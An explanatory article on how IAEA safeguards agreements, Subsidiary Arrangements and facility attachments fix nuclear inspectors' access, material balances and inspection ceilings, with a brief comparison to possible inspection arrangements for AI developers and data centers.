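# Subsidiary arrangements and facility attachments: how nuclear inspection access is fixed, and whether the same method could fix access to AI developers and data centers

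## The layers of a safeguards agreement

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material (uranium, plutonium and thorium) into weapons. Inspectors measure the material, compare the results with the plant's accounts, put seals and cameras on stores and equipment, and send samples to IAEA laboratories. A treaty and an agreement that each state signs with the IAEA give inspectors the right to do this, but neither sets the details for any particular plant. Confidential technical documents called Subsidiary Arrangements, which include a facility attachment for each plant, specify which points routine inspectors may visit, which records they may read and how often they visit.

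### What the IAEA verifies, and for whom

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force on 5 March 1970. It recognizes China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, and under Article III it must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The promise does not rule out all military uses of nuclear material. Rockwood (2013), in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*, traces the wording to states that wanted to keep the right to nuclear propulsion for their navies.

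The IAEA does this checking for the benefit of all the other states and reports its conclusions once a year. The IAEA (2022) offers "credible assurances" in its safeguards glossary and says that absolute assurance is impossible. It also relies on deterrence, because a government that expects early detection has less reason to cheat.

The formal objective is the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), once a certain amount of fissile material is missing from the accounts, nobody can rule out that the state has built a bomb. The state also needs a certain time to convert the material into a form that a weapon can use. The IAEA therefore sets goals for both quantity and time, which differ between, say, low-enriched and high-enriched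 uranium.

For two decades inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared. After the discovery of a secret nuclear weapons program in Iraq, the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that directs its work, affirmed in February 1992 that the IAEA must verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. The IAEA now looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Facility attachments mainly concern declared sites, because the IAEA and a state can write one only for a plant the IAEA knows about.

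### From the treaty down to the plant

A state that joins the IAEA must still consent to inspection of its plants, usually by concluding a safeguards agreement. Rockwood explains that the safeguards clauses in the IAEA's founding Statute do not take effect automatically.

A non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT negotiates a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. A committee open to every IAEA member worked out the template, which is published as the information circular INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's Board approved the template on 20 April 1971, according to the agency's glossary (Rockwood gives 1972, the year the text was published). Part I contains the basic undertakings and Part II the procedures. The Board also approves each state's agreement, which enters into force when the state confirms in writing that it has met its constitutional requirements. In many countries these include a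 vote in parliament. Sometimes a regional inspectorate, such as that of the European Atomic Energy Community, is also a party. Later amendments need the consent of both sides.

The five nuclear-weapon states have a different kind of safeguards agreement, in which each volunteers a list of civilian plants and the IAEA may choose which to inspect. Some states without a comprehensive agreement accept safeguards only on named items, often because a foreign supplier insisted. Many states have also signed an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access, for instance to uranium mines and to every building on a nuclear site.

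Subsidiary Arrangements come below the agreement and consist of a General Part, which applies to the whole state, and a separate attachment for each facility. Places that hold small amounts of nuclear material, such as hospitals and universities, can also have attachments. The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (1974) is the blank template for these documents under the NPT. The two sides amend the arrangements by an exchange of notes, a pair of formal letters, and the change takes effect on the date the notes specify. The Board does not vote on the arrangements.

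| Layer | Who approves it | How it changes | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty (NPT) | Each state that joins | Its parties vote on an amendment and ratify it | Yes |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | The state and the IAEA's Board | Both parties agree an amendment | Yes, as an IAEA information circular |
| General Part | The state and the IAEA, without a Board vote | Exchange of notes | Only the blank model |
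| Facility attachment | The state and the IAEA, without a Board vote | Exchange of notes | No |

The model also has an annex with an even less formal process for changes. It lists the state's facilities and the maximum inspection effort that the IAEA may spend on each category of facility. The IAEA counts this effort in person-days, where one person-day is one inspector's access to a plant for up to eight hours in a day. The IAEA updates the list itself, using information that the state has provided and the IAEA has verified, and then sends the government a copy.

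The lower layers are secret because paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 forbids the IAEA to publish what it learns in carrying out an agreement, apart from summaries that the Board and the states concerned have approved. Plant operators have commercial reasons to want this secrecy. As a result, outsiders can read the model attachment but cannot check how far any actual attachment departs from it.

A facility attachment starts from design information, the state's description of a plant's layout, purpose, capacity and material flows. The state gives this description on an IAEA questionnaire, and inspectors check it on site. The IAEA uses it to divide the plant into material balance areas, zones for which it can measure and balance everything that enters, leaves or stays. Within these areas it picks key measurement points, where the material is in a form that inspectors can measure. A strategic point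 is any place, chosen from the design information, to which routine inspectors have access. Strategic points include key measurement points and places where the IAEA mounts a camera or applies a seal.

### Paragraph 39 and what it leaves open

Paragraph 39 of INFCIRC/153 links the agreement to the documents under it. It obliges the IAEA and the state to make Subsidiary Arrangements that specify "how the procedures laid down in the Agreement are to be applied", in as much detail as the IAEA needs to do its work effectively and efficiently. It also lets the two sides extend or change the arrangements without amending the agreement. Paragraph 40 sets a target of 90 days for bringing them into force.

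The agreement can therefore stay short and general. For example, it confines routine inspectors to strategic points but does not list them. It requires a special report when losses of material exceed a limit, but leaves the limit to the Subsidiary Arrangements. When an operator rebuilds a process line, or a better measuring instrument comes into use, the IAEA and the state can revise the attachment without amending the agreement. INFCIRC/153 provides for such changes by having the IAEA re-examine design information in light of new operating conditions, new safeguards technology and its own experience. Without paragraph 39, each such revision would have to go back to the Board and perhaps to a national parliament.

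The IAEA has used the same route for changes that affect many states at once. In 1990 its Director General presented the Board with a uniform policy on which side pays for what, and according to Rockwood the staff have since written it into the Subsidiary Arrangements to all safeguards agreements. In 1992, after a decision by the Board, the IAEA began changing the deadline for design information through Code 3.1 of the General Part, a change Iran later contested. Most pages of the model are dated 12 March 1974, but those on design information date from July 1992 and those on the IAEA's statements to the state from January 1995.

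This flexibility has two limits. Both sides must agree to a change, so a government can block a proposed strategic point and the IAEA can refuse to drop one. Also, on a plain reading, Subsidiary Arrangements only set out how to apply procedures already in the agreement, so an exchange of notes could not give the IAEA a kind of inspection that the agreement lacks. The second limit is harder to apply in practice, because a deadline or a list of places can decide whether a right is of any use.

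Under the additional protocol, by contrast, Subsidiary Arrangements are optional, and either the state or the IAEA may ask for them. They form Codes 11 to 18 of the General Part. Where none exist, the IAEA applies the protocol's procedures as written, since they are detailed enough to use directly.

### The General Part, code by code

The first ten codes in the IAEA's model belong to the safeguards agreement. They show what the two sides settle once for the whole state and what they leave to each facility attachment.

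Code 1 sets out the contacts between the state and the IAEA. The state names the authority responsible for its nuclear accounts and decides whether letters reach it directly or through its mission in Vienna. The IAEA names a contact for accidents involving its inspectors.

Code 2 describes the national accounting system on which the IAEA's own checks depend. It lists the functions the system must perform, such as measuring what a plant receives, ships and loses, estimating the error in those measurements, and resolving differences between a shipper's figure and a receiver's. The state then fills in which laws apply and which office does each job. It also discloses whether that office has regulatory power, carries out audits or makes independent measurements, so the IAEA can judge how far it can rely on the national figures.

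Code 3, the longest of the ten, sets out what the state must report and when. After design information, it covers radiation protection, the initial report on all nuclear material, and then the regular accounting reports. The state reports changes in a plant's inventory within 30 days after the end of the month in which they occur. It sends a material balance within 30 days after the operator completes a physical inventory, which is a count and measurement of the material present. It must send a special report on an unusual loss within 72 hours, by "cable, telex, or telephone". It must also give advance notice of exports and imports that exceed one effective kilogram, a unit that weights nuclear material by type and enrichment. The notice must arrive two weeks before an export is prepared for shipment and seven days before an import is unpacked.

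The model refers to the attachments most often in Code 3. The General Part sets the 30-day limit for a material balance, but the attachment sets how often the operator takes the inventory that starts the 30 days. The 72-hour limit applies to the whole state, but the size of the loss that triggers it varies from plant to plant. The attachment also identifies the significant changes to a plant that the state must report in advance, and sets how long operators keep the records that the IAEA may ask about.

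Code 4 contains the IAEA's obligations in return. Twice a year the agency sends the state a tally of the nuclear material in the country, based on the state's own reports. It also sends a list of transfers for which it cannot find a matching entry from the other side, and figures on how late the reports arrived. It must report the result of each inspection within 60 days, unless the attachment sets another time. A state that disagrees with any of these statements has 30 days to object.

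Under Code 5, the IAEA may publish approximate totals of nuclear material in four categories and a list of facilities. The list gives each facility's type and, for reactors and some other plants, its capacity. It may also include names and locations. This information is limited and does not show the public what inspectors do at a site.

Codes 6, 7, 8 and 10 are mostly forms. For example, a state that wants safeguards lifted from uranium intended for a non-nuclear use has to explain on the form why nobody could practicably recover the material afterwards, and the IAEA countersigns. Similar forms cover exemptions, notices of exports and imports, and the IAEA's inventory statements. Code 10 supplies the accounting report forms with instructions.

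Code 9 covers the inspectors. An inspector carries a signed assignment naming the facilities and the dates. If the state requires visas, it must issue free multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. The IAEA sends the state a periodic program that gives the number of announced visits to each facility and, for unannounced inspections, only the periods in which they may occur. The state may have a representative accompany the inspector on an unannounced visit, but the inspector need not wait for one to arrive.

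Even Code 9 of the General Part does not specify where inside the plant the inspector may go. The General Part covers the offices, deadlines and paperwork, while the facility attachment covers nearly everything physical about a routine inspection.

### From nuclear plants to AI developers

The strategic points in an attachment limit inspectors' access only during routine inspections. Rockwood notes that the restriction does not apply to ad hoc or special inspections. The IAEA carries out ad hoc inspections before an attachment is in force and to check transfers into or out of the state, and it may seek special inspections when ordinary information is not enough. An attachment would therefore be a convenience for both sides unless it covered most of the access that matters, in which case whoever controls the drafting would control a good part of the inspection.

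The other question is whether the same method could work for artificial intelligence. A general right of access to an AI developer, like one to a nuclear plant, would not specify the particular machines, files or records that an outside checker needs to see. An "AI attachment", a document that does not yet exist, would set out that access for one developer or data center, as a facility attachment does for one plant.

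Five terms are needed for the comparison:

- An evaluator is a person or body outside an AI developer that tests its models or checks its claims.
- A training cluster is the set of linked AI chips, usually in one or a few data centers, on which a developer trains a model.
- A log is a record that hardware or software writes as it runs, for example of which job used which chips and when.
- Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who holds a copy can run it.
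- A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some stage of training, from which the developer can resume the run or test the model as it then was.

Inspectors can detect missing uranium by measuring the mass that remains, but someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. A facility attachment that balances what goes in against what comes out would therefore need a different basis for weights, though perhaps not for chips.

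## What a facility attachment specifies

A facility attachment is developed in steps, starting with the operator's questionnaire and ending with the choice of measurement points, seals and cameras and the plant's own rules for records and reports. No attachment, blank or completed, appears to be public, but much of its content is clear because the published documents refer to the attachment wherever they leave a point open.

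### The questionnaire and the site check

The IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* (2020) for conversion and fuel plants has 40 questions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which collects the form from American operators, estimates that completing it takes 360 hours.

The operator starts with the plant's owner, purpose, status and working shifts, then attaches drawings that show fences, entrances, laboratories, stores, waste areas and the routes nuclear material follows through the buildings. A flow diagram shows each stage of the process and where uranium can settle and remain inside equipment, which is called "hold-up". For the feed, the product and all material in between, the operator gives the chemical form, the enrichment (the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), the batch size and the number of shipments each month. The operator must describe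 scrap and every waste stream in the same way.

Question 36 requires the most work. For each point where the plant measures nuclear material, the operator fills in a separate sheet with 19 entries. They cover the instruments, how staff take samples, the expected random and systematic errors, the calibration schedule, and the calculation that turns a raw reading into a figure in the accounts. In question 37 the operator explains how it combines these errors into one overall limit. The operator's flowsheet already marks the plant's own measurement points and accounting areas, so the operator makes the first sketch of the inspection plan.

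Inspectors use the completed form as a checklist. The IAEA's guide to facilitating its verification work (2014) separates examining design documents from verifying them at the plant. It treats verification as something to schedule over a plant's life, including during construction and modification. It also provides for a list of essential equipment, the items without which the plant could not operate. The list still matters after a plant closes, because the IAEA glossary treats a plant as decommissioned for safeguards purposes only once its essential equipment has been removed or made unusable.

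### Drawing the material balance areas

Under INFCIRC/153, a zone counts as a material balance area only if the amount of nuclear material in each transfer in or out, and the amount held inside, can be determined. A room with an unmeasured waste pipe fails the first requirement, and a vessel that nobody can empty or measure fails the second.

Many different divisions of a plant can pass both tests, so INFCIRC/153 also gives the IAEA criteria for choosing among them. The size of an area should depend on how accurately staff can close its material balance. An error of 0.1 percent amounts to 10 kg on a flow of 10 tonnes and 200 kg on a flow of 200 tonnes. The IAEA should also use walls, seals and cameras where it can. If a store has one door and a camera covers it, a measurement at that door captures the whole flow, and inspectors can concentrate their effort there. The IAEA's standard agreement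 text also lists containment, meaning a plant's physical barriers, as a means of defining these areas.

The IAEA may merge several of the operator's accounting areas into one when that meets its verification needs. A state may ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive process step.

The form of the material matters as much as the layout. In an "item facility", such as most reactors, the uranium stays in separate objects that inspectors can count and identify. In a "bulk handling facility", such as a fuel plant, it passes through the process as gas, powder and pellets, and inspectors have to weigh, sample and analyze it. The IAEA glossary gives the example of a bulk plant divided into one area for storing and assembling finished fuel items and another for processing loose material. Each plant's attachment defines its areas.

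### Measurement points, strategic points and equipment

Within each area the IAEA selects key measurement points, where material can be measured as it crosses a boundary (flow points) or where it rests (inventory points). They include inputs, outputs, stores and measured discards. The attachment gives each point a code, and the state lists that code with every batch it reports from there. A batch is a quantity of material that one set of measurements describes, such as one drum of powder or a tray of identical pellets.

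INFCIRC/153 defines strategic points as locations that, taken together under normal conditions, give the IAEA the information "necessary and sufficient" for its safeguards measures. The IAEA can cite "sufficient" when it asks for another point to fill a gap, and a state can cite "necessary" when it objects to a point that would add nothing. Because the test applies to the whole set, the two sides cannot judge a proposed camera position without knowing what the other points already cover.

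Seals and cameras reduce how much inspectors have to measure. If inspectors weigh a cylinder of uranium, confirm its enrichment and seal its valve, an intact seal at the next visit lets them rely on the earlier measurement. A camera can show whether anyone moved a container between visits. Neither device replaces the accounts. A seal can show that nobody has opened a cylinder, but someone must have measured the contents correctly before it was sealed.

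The IAEA's standard text also commits the agency to use instruments at certain strategic points as far as technology permits, and to use random sampling when it evaluates flows. The equipment in the agency's 2014 guide includes secure electronic mailboxes and unattended instruments that transmit data from the plant.

### What the published documents leave to the attachment

The table lists the settings that the IAEA's model General Part leaves to the facility attachment, and those in the IAEA's *Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (2017), the model text of Code 10.

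| Subject | What the attachment settles | Where the model refers to it |
|---|---|---|
| Areas and points | Boundaries of each material balance area; codes for the plant, its areas and its measurement points | Code 10 |
| Design changes | Particular changes that the state must announce in advance | Codes 3.1.6 and 3.1.7 |
| Inventory changes | Whether the state reports them one by one or in a consolidated list | Code 3.4.1 |
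| Physical inventory | How often the operator measures all the material present | Code 3.4.2 |
| Special reports | The losses, and the changes of containment, that require one | Code 3.5.1 |
| Records | How long the operator keeps them | Note to Code 3.5 |
| IAEA statements | Deadlines for inspection results and for conclusions, if they differ from the standard 60 days | Code 4.1.3 |

The attachment is also the natural place to list the strategic points and to set the plant's inspection effort within the agreement's limits. Actual attachments may use different headings.

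Details such as the record retention period and the loss limit can have large effects. The IAEA may ask a state to clarify a report only for as long as the operator retains the relevant records, so a short retention period leaves less time for questions. If the loss limit is too high, a state need not send a special report on losses that inspectors would want to know about within days. If it is too low, the state will keep sending special reports about ordinary measurement error.

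Code 10 sets out how the plant's records feed the IAEA's accounts. The state sends three main kinds of accounting report for each area. An inventory change report lists every batch that entered or left, a physical inventory listing lists every batch staff found when they measured the stock, and a material balance report adds up the totals. Each entry carries a two-letter code for the type of event, such as RD for a domestic receipt, SF for an export or LD for a measured discard. For enriched uranium, the state reports both the total uranium and the fissile part.

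The format also leaves an audit trail. The state numbers all the reports from one area in a single sequence, so a missing report leaves a gap. An official who corrects an entry must cite the report and line that contained the mistake. Inspectors can compare each entry with the plant's source data behind it, such as container weights and laboratory results.

### An illustrative fuel plant

The following plant and all its figures are invented. Its process follows the same stages as the Exxon Nuclear plant in Richland, Washington, which trainees toured in 1983 during Los Alamos National Laboratory's *International Training Course on Implementation of State Systems of Accounting*. Uranium arrives as uranium hexafluoride in steel cylinders. The plant converts it to uranium dioxide powder, presses the powder into pellets and hardens them in a furnace. Workers load the pellets into metal rods and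 bundle the rods into fuel assemblies for a reactor.

The IAEA divides the plant into three material balance areas. The receipt store holds unopened cylinders. The process area runs from where workers empty a cylinder to where they weld a rod shut. In the product store, workers bundle the welded rods into assemblies. The weld is a convenient boundary because loose pellets become a numbered rod that an inspector can count. In the table, numbers mark flow points and letters mark inventory points.

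| Point | Place | What staff measure or check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entrance to the receipt store | Weight and enrichment of each arriving cylinder |
| 2 | Receipt store to process area | Weight of each cylinder before and after emptying |
| 3 | Process area to product store | Uranium-235 in each welded rod, and the weight of its pellets |
| 4 | Process area to waste treatment | Uranium in drums, filters and liquid discards |
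| 5 | Exit from the product store | Serial number and rod records of each assembly |
| A | Receipt store | Cylinders in stock |
| B | Process area | Powder in containers and vessels |
| C | Process area | Pellets, unfinished rods and scrap |
| D | Product store | Finished rods and assemblies |

All nine are strategic points. The IAEA also installs a camera over the cylinder door and seals cylinders that will stay in the store for months. It seals the receipt store's emergency exit too, because a cylinder could fit through it. Although nobody measures uranium at the exit, it is a strategic point because the flow figures at points 1 and 2 are complete only if no cylinder leaves another way.

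Another team could reasonably divide the plant differently. The IAEA could, for example, place the boundary after pellet production and include rod loading in the product area. Inspectors would then have to verify loose pellets at the boundary instead of welded rods. On the 1983 course, four groups of trainees spent two days designing safeguards for a low-enriched uranium fuel plant, and the staff then compared the designs.

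### Calculating one material balance

A material balance covers the period between two physical inventories, which is one year in this example. Staff start with the opening stock, add receipts and subtract everything that left. The result is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be present. They then measure what is actually there. The difference is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments and discards − measured closing stock

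| Kilograms of uranium | Receipt store | Process area | Product store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 30,000 | 12,000 | 40,000 |
| Receipts | 202,500 | 195,000 | 192,500 |
| Shipments to the next area or a customer | 195,000 | 192,500 | 190,000 |
| Waste and measured discards | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Book closing stock | 37,500 | 14,200 | 42,500 |
| Measured closing stock | 37,500 | 14,140 | 42,500 |
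| **Material unaccounted for** | **0** | **60** | **0** |

In the process area, 12,000 + 195,000 − 192,500 − 300 gives a book stock of 14,200 kg. Staff find 14,140 kg, so the MUF is 60 kg. The stores balance exactly because they hold countable items. If each cylinder holds 1,500 kg, the receipt store started with 20 cylinders, received 135 and sent out 130, and inspectors count the remaining 25. A missing cylinder would appear as a gap of 1,500 kg. (The example ignores the small residue that stays in an emptied cylinder.)

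When a plant receives material from outside, IAEA rules require it to record the delivery at the shipper's figure, even if its own measurement differs. If the supplier declares 1,502 kg and the fuel plant measures 1,500 kg, the plant books a receipt of 1,502 kg and a separate shipper/receiver difference of 2 kg. The accountants subtract that difference from the book stock before they calculate MUF. A supplier's error therefore does not look like a loss at the fuel plant, and the IAEA can watch for a supplier whose figures are consistently high.

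The 60 kg in the process area need not have gone anywhere. Every figure in the balance is a measurement with an error, and the errors almost never cancel exactly. Suppose the standard uncertainties are 40 kg for the opening stock, 100 kg for receipts, 200 kg for finished rods, 30 kg for waste and 40 kg for the closing stock. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the MUF is the square root of the sum of their squares:

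√(40² + 100² + 200² + 30² + 40²) ≈ 233 kg

A MUF of 60 kg is only about a quarter of this uncertainty, so it is not evidence of a loss. A plant that has diverted nothing could also have a negative MUF, meaning that it measures more uranium on site than its books show. If the rod scanner read 0.1 percent too high throughout the year, the accounts would overstate shipments by about 190 kg and the MUF would fall to about −130 kg. Hold-up and record-keeping mistakes also change the figure. Because some error is expected, a plant that processes 195 tonnes of powder and reports a MUF of exactly zero every year would warrant a closer check of its bookkeeping.

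The operator, the state and the IAEA each test the MUF against its uncertainty. The IAEA does this to decide whether legitimate measurement error can explain the MUF. The test has limited power in a large plant. If someone removed 150 kg of pellets and the records stayed the same, the MUF would rise from 60 to 210 kg, still within one standard uncertainty. If the alarm threshold were three standard uncertainties, the MUF would have to reach about 700 kg to trigger it.

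A thief with access to the records could even hide the theft of 150 kg of pellets by adding 150 kg to the figure for waste, which would leave the MUF at 60 kg. To counter this, inspectors take their own measurements of a sample of the plant's items, including waste drums, and compare the results with the operator's figures.

Closing the balance more often also helps. In near real time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed data on each item and gives the IAEA access to the data almost immediately. The IAEA glossary describes this method as particularly suited to areas with a large throughput. In the example, a monthly balance would involve only a twelfth of the flow. If the flow errors shrank in proportion and staff could measure the stock as well as before, the uncertainty would fall from 233 kg to about 60 kg. But staff can rarely measure uranium inside running equipment that well. The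 operator must estimate the amount in each piece of equipment and state the uncertainty.

A balance in total uranium would also miss a substitution. If someone replaced 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 4 percent with the same weight of natural uranium, which contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the total would not change, but the plant would have lost about 33 kg of uranium-235. Staff therefore calculate a separate balance for the fissile part.

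### When the design information is wrong

The IAEA's guide on the provision of information describes states' declarations as the basis for the agency's verification work, and warns that their quality and timeliness strongly affect its efficiency. Incomplete design information can also leave the material balance incomplete, because the balance depends on an accurate description of the plant.

Some errors in design information create false alarms. Suppose the operator installs a dust collector that does not appear in the design information, and 150 kg of powder gathers inside it. Staff who follow the old inventory procedure will miss the powder, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) will rise by 150 kg. The effect disappears the following year if the same 150 kg stays in the collector, because it is missing from both the opening and closing stock. If maintenance workers later find the powder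 between inventories, the plant must report an "accidental gain". By then, inspectors will have spent two or three years on a discrepancy that a line about the collector in the questionnaire would have explained.

Wrong error estimates distort the test. If the plant replaces its rod scanner with a less accurate one, and the uncertainty for rods doubles from 200 to 400 kg, the overall uncertainty rises from 233 to about 417 kg. An MUF of 500 kg would look like a serious anomaly under the old figure but fairly ordinary under the new one. An operator could try to hide a loss by overstating its measurement errors, which is one reason for inspectors to check the plant's measurement system as well as its stock.

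An undeclared route is more dangerous because it may cause no discrepancy. If a second loading door led straight to the conversion line, the operator could bring in 10,000 kg of undeclared uranium, process it at night and take it out through the same door. None of it would pass a key measurement point or enter the accounts, so the MUF would still be 60 kg and better scales would not help. Inspectors could discover the door by comparing the drawings with the building, or notice signs such as more waste or longer running hours than the declared production requires.

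Changes to the building can also make equipment ineffective. A new wall may block a camera's view, and a new corridor may bypass a sealed exit. The list of strategic points then no longer matches the plant, and inspectors have no routine access to the new corridor until the two sides revise the attachment, though they may still enter it to verify the design information.

The General Part tries to prevent this by setting deadlines for reporting changes. Under the IAEA's model, a state must report a proposed significant change, including any that the attachment lists, as soon as the decision to modify the plant is made. It must send details of the finished work as soon as possible after completion. The state can report all other changes in the first inventory change report after the work is complete. An operator could therefore argue that the state need not tell the IAEA about a new door until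 it was already in use, unless the attachment lists the door as a significant change. Separate deadlines, which Iran later disputed, apply to entirely new plants.

Old attachments can cause trouble even at cooperative plants. According to the NRC, the attachments for the American fuel plants that the IAEA selected around the 1980s were negotiated independently and were inconsistent. Revising them and the questionnaires they were based on took significant effort.

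## How often inspectors come and where they may go

A facility attachment lists the strategic points in a plant, but inspectors can also enter under rules that do not depend on the list. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (IAEA, INFCIRC/153, 1972) provides for ad hoc, routine and special inspections, and separately for visits to verify design information. Only routine inspections depend on the Subsidiary Arrangements for access. Because these are the regular visits, the attachment still governs most inspection at a declared plant in an ordinary year.

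### Access and notice

| Visit | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design information verification | Compare the plant with the state's description of it | The facility | One week |
| Ad hoc inspection of the initial inventory | Check the state's first report on its nuclear material, and changes since then | Any location where the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material | One week |
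| Ad hoc inspection of a transfer | Identify and measure material entering or leaving the state | Any location named in the state's notice of the transfer | 24 hours |
| Routine inspection | Compare reports with records, verify the material, look into the causes of material unaccounted for | Strategic points, plus accounting and operating records | 24 hours for stores and processing plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent; one week elsewhere; none for a random portion |
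| Special inspection | Check a special report, or fill a gap that ordinary information leaves | Additional locations or information, in agreement with the state | As promptly as possible after the two sides consult |

Inspectors have broad access to check the initial inventory only until the Subsidiary Arrangements specify the strategic points, so an attachment can narrow what they may see. Suppose the operator of the invented fuel plant also keeps a few drums of scrap in a laboratory that is not one of the nine strategic points. If the state's initial report mentions uranium in the laboratory, inspectors may go there before the attachment is in force. Afterwards, a routine inspector may read the records for those drums but may not enter the laboratory to weigh them. In exchange, the IAEA gains the right to install its own instruments and apply seals, which it may do only where the Subsidiary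 Arrangements provide for them.

At a strategic point, inspectors may measure the material themselves, check the calibration of the operator's instruments, watch staff take samples, and obtain duplicates for the IAEA. They may not run equipment or give orders to the plant's staff, so if they want a tank emptied, they have to ask the operator.

INFCIRC/153 lets the IAEA carry out a portion of its routine inspections without notice, chosen by random sampling. In doing so, the IAEA must take account of the operating program the state has sent it. Inspectors have the same access on these inspections as on announced routine ones.

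The state also has some say over who comes. The IAEA gives the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

Inspectors verifying design information may visit parts of a plant that are not on the list of strategic points. With a week's notice, an inspector can check whether a new corridor matches the drawings. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) cites a 1991 IAEA paper that called this a "continuing right", which lasts after the plant starts operating and after it closes. According to the review, inspectors rarely went back to check a design again. These visits also have a narrower purpose than inspections, since INFCIRC/153 ties the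 powers to measure material and examine records to inspections.

### Special inspections

An inspection counts as special if it goes beyond the routine effort that the agreement allows, or if it involves places or information that ad hoc and routine inspectors cannot reach. The IAEA may ask for one when it considers that information from the state and the results of routine inspections are not enough for it to do its job. The two sides must then consult at once, and any additional access needs the state's agreement. If they disagree, the state can ask the Board to consider the question, or either side can request arbitration by a panel whose decisions bind both. If the Board decides that an action by the state is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to take it without delay, even while a dispute is under way.

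The IAEA has seldom used this power. Before 1993 it had carried out one special inspection, in Romania, at the request of a government that wanted to clarify what its predecessor had done. In mid-1992 the IAEA began ad hoc inspections in North Korea to check the country's initial report. North Korea had declared that it separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign, but the IAEA's analysis of samples pointed to several campaigns. American satellite images then showed two structures near the reprocessing plant that looked like disguised waste stores. North Korea said they were military sites and refused entry.

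The Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection, and the Board called on North Korea to accept it without delay. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board found it in breach of its agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council, which could not compel it to comply either. The request exposed the breach, but the inspectors did not get into the two structures. Rosenthal and colleagues write that special inspections came to seem confrontational and were to be sought only with a compelling case to put to the Board.

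### The ceilings on routine inspection

INFCIRC/153 limits how much routine inspection a state must accept. The limits are in the agreement itself, so the two sides cannot raise them through an attachment. They may agree to change the limits only if the Board finds the change reasonable.

The calculation uses the effective kilogram, a measure in which material counts for more the closer it is to weapons use. One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the IAEA multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction, so 1,000 kg at 4 percent is 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms. Natural uranium has a fixed factor of 0.0001, so ten tonnes make one effective kilogram. The factor for thorium and the most heavily depleted uranium is half that.

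In the table, E is the plant's inventory or its annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. A person-year is 300 person-days.

| Plant | Ceiling on routine inspection each year |
|---|---|
| Any plant with no more than 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Reactor or sealed store | One sixth of a person-year (50 person-days) |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent | 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is greater |
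| All other plants | One third of a person-year plus 0.4 × E (100 + 0.4 × E person-days) |

The threshold for small holdings is 5 kg of plutonium, about 3.1 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent, or 50 tonnes of natural uranium. The IAEA's significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 10 tonnes for natural uranium, so a store that gets one routine inspection a year could contain five significant quantities of natural uranium but less than one of plutonium. One visit a year is still easier to defend for natural uranium than for plutonium, because a state would need much longer to turn natural uranium into weapons material.

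Take a fuel plant that processes 400 tonnes of uranium a year at 4 percent enrichment:

E = 400,000 × 0.04² = 640 effective kilograms

Ceiling = 100 + 0.4 × 640 = 356 person-days

That would allow one inspector to be there almost every day of the year. The smaller plant in the previous section ships 190 tonnes a year. If that is its full capacity and all the uranium is enriched to 4 percent, E is 304 and the ceiling is about 222 person-days.

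A plant that handles 5,000 kg of plutonium a year falls under the square-root formula:

Ceiling = 30 × √5,000 ≈ 2,121 person-days

This is enough for almost six inspectors every day. Because of the square root, the ceiling grows more slowly than throughput. Doubling throughput to 10,000 kg would raise the ceiling by about 41 percent, to 3,000 person-days. Small plants get the minimum of 450 person-days, since the formula gives more than that only when E is above 225.

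The inspection ceiling rises sharply just above 5 percent enrichment, though the product is physically little different. A plant that processes 10 tonnes a year at exactly 5 percent has a ceiling of 110 person-days. At 5.1 percent the formula gives 153, and the minimum raises that to 450.

"Annual throughput" is measured at a plant's nominal capacity, so running the plant at half speed does not halve the inspection ceiling. For reactors and sealed stores, INFCIRC/153 sets a total for the whole state by allowing 50 person-days for each facility. A state with ten such facilities has a total of 500 person-days, and on this wording the IAEA may spend more than 50 on one reactor and less on another. A state that thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular plants can ask for consultations, but it has no veto.

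### How the IAEA decides the actual number

The ceilings are seldom a good guide to actual inspection effort. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a paper for its Board, acknowledges that for certain types of plant the maximum is "often much higher" than the effort the agency needs. INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to keep the number, length and intensity of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. Inspections may be no more intensive than the agency needs to keep an unbroken record of the flow and stock of material. The IAEA and the state agree on an actual figure, within these limits, in the Subsidiary Arrangements.

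Paragraph 81 lists what the IAEA should weigh when it sets the figure. Loose powder requires more inspection work than sealed fuel rods, and high-enriched uranium more than low-enriched. A state can receive fewer visits if its accounting office is independent of the plant operators, if its reports arrive on time and match what inspectors find, and if the material unaccounted for is small and well measured. The links between a country's nuclear plants also matter, because when one plant ships to another, inspectors can compare the two sets of records. They can do the same across borders if the IAEA also inspects the supplier. Better instruments and random sampling can replace some visits.

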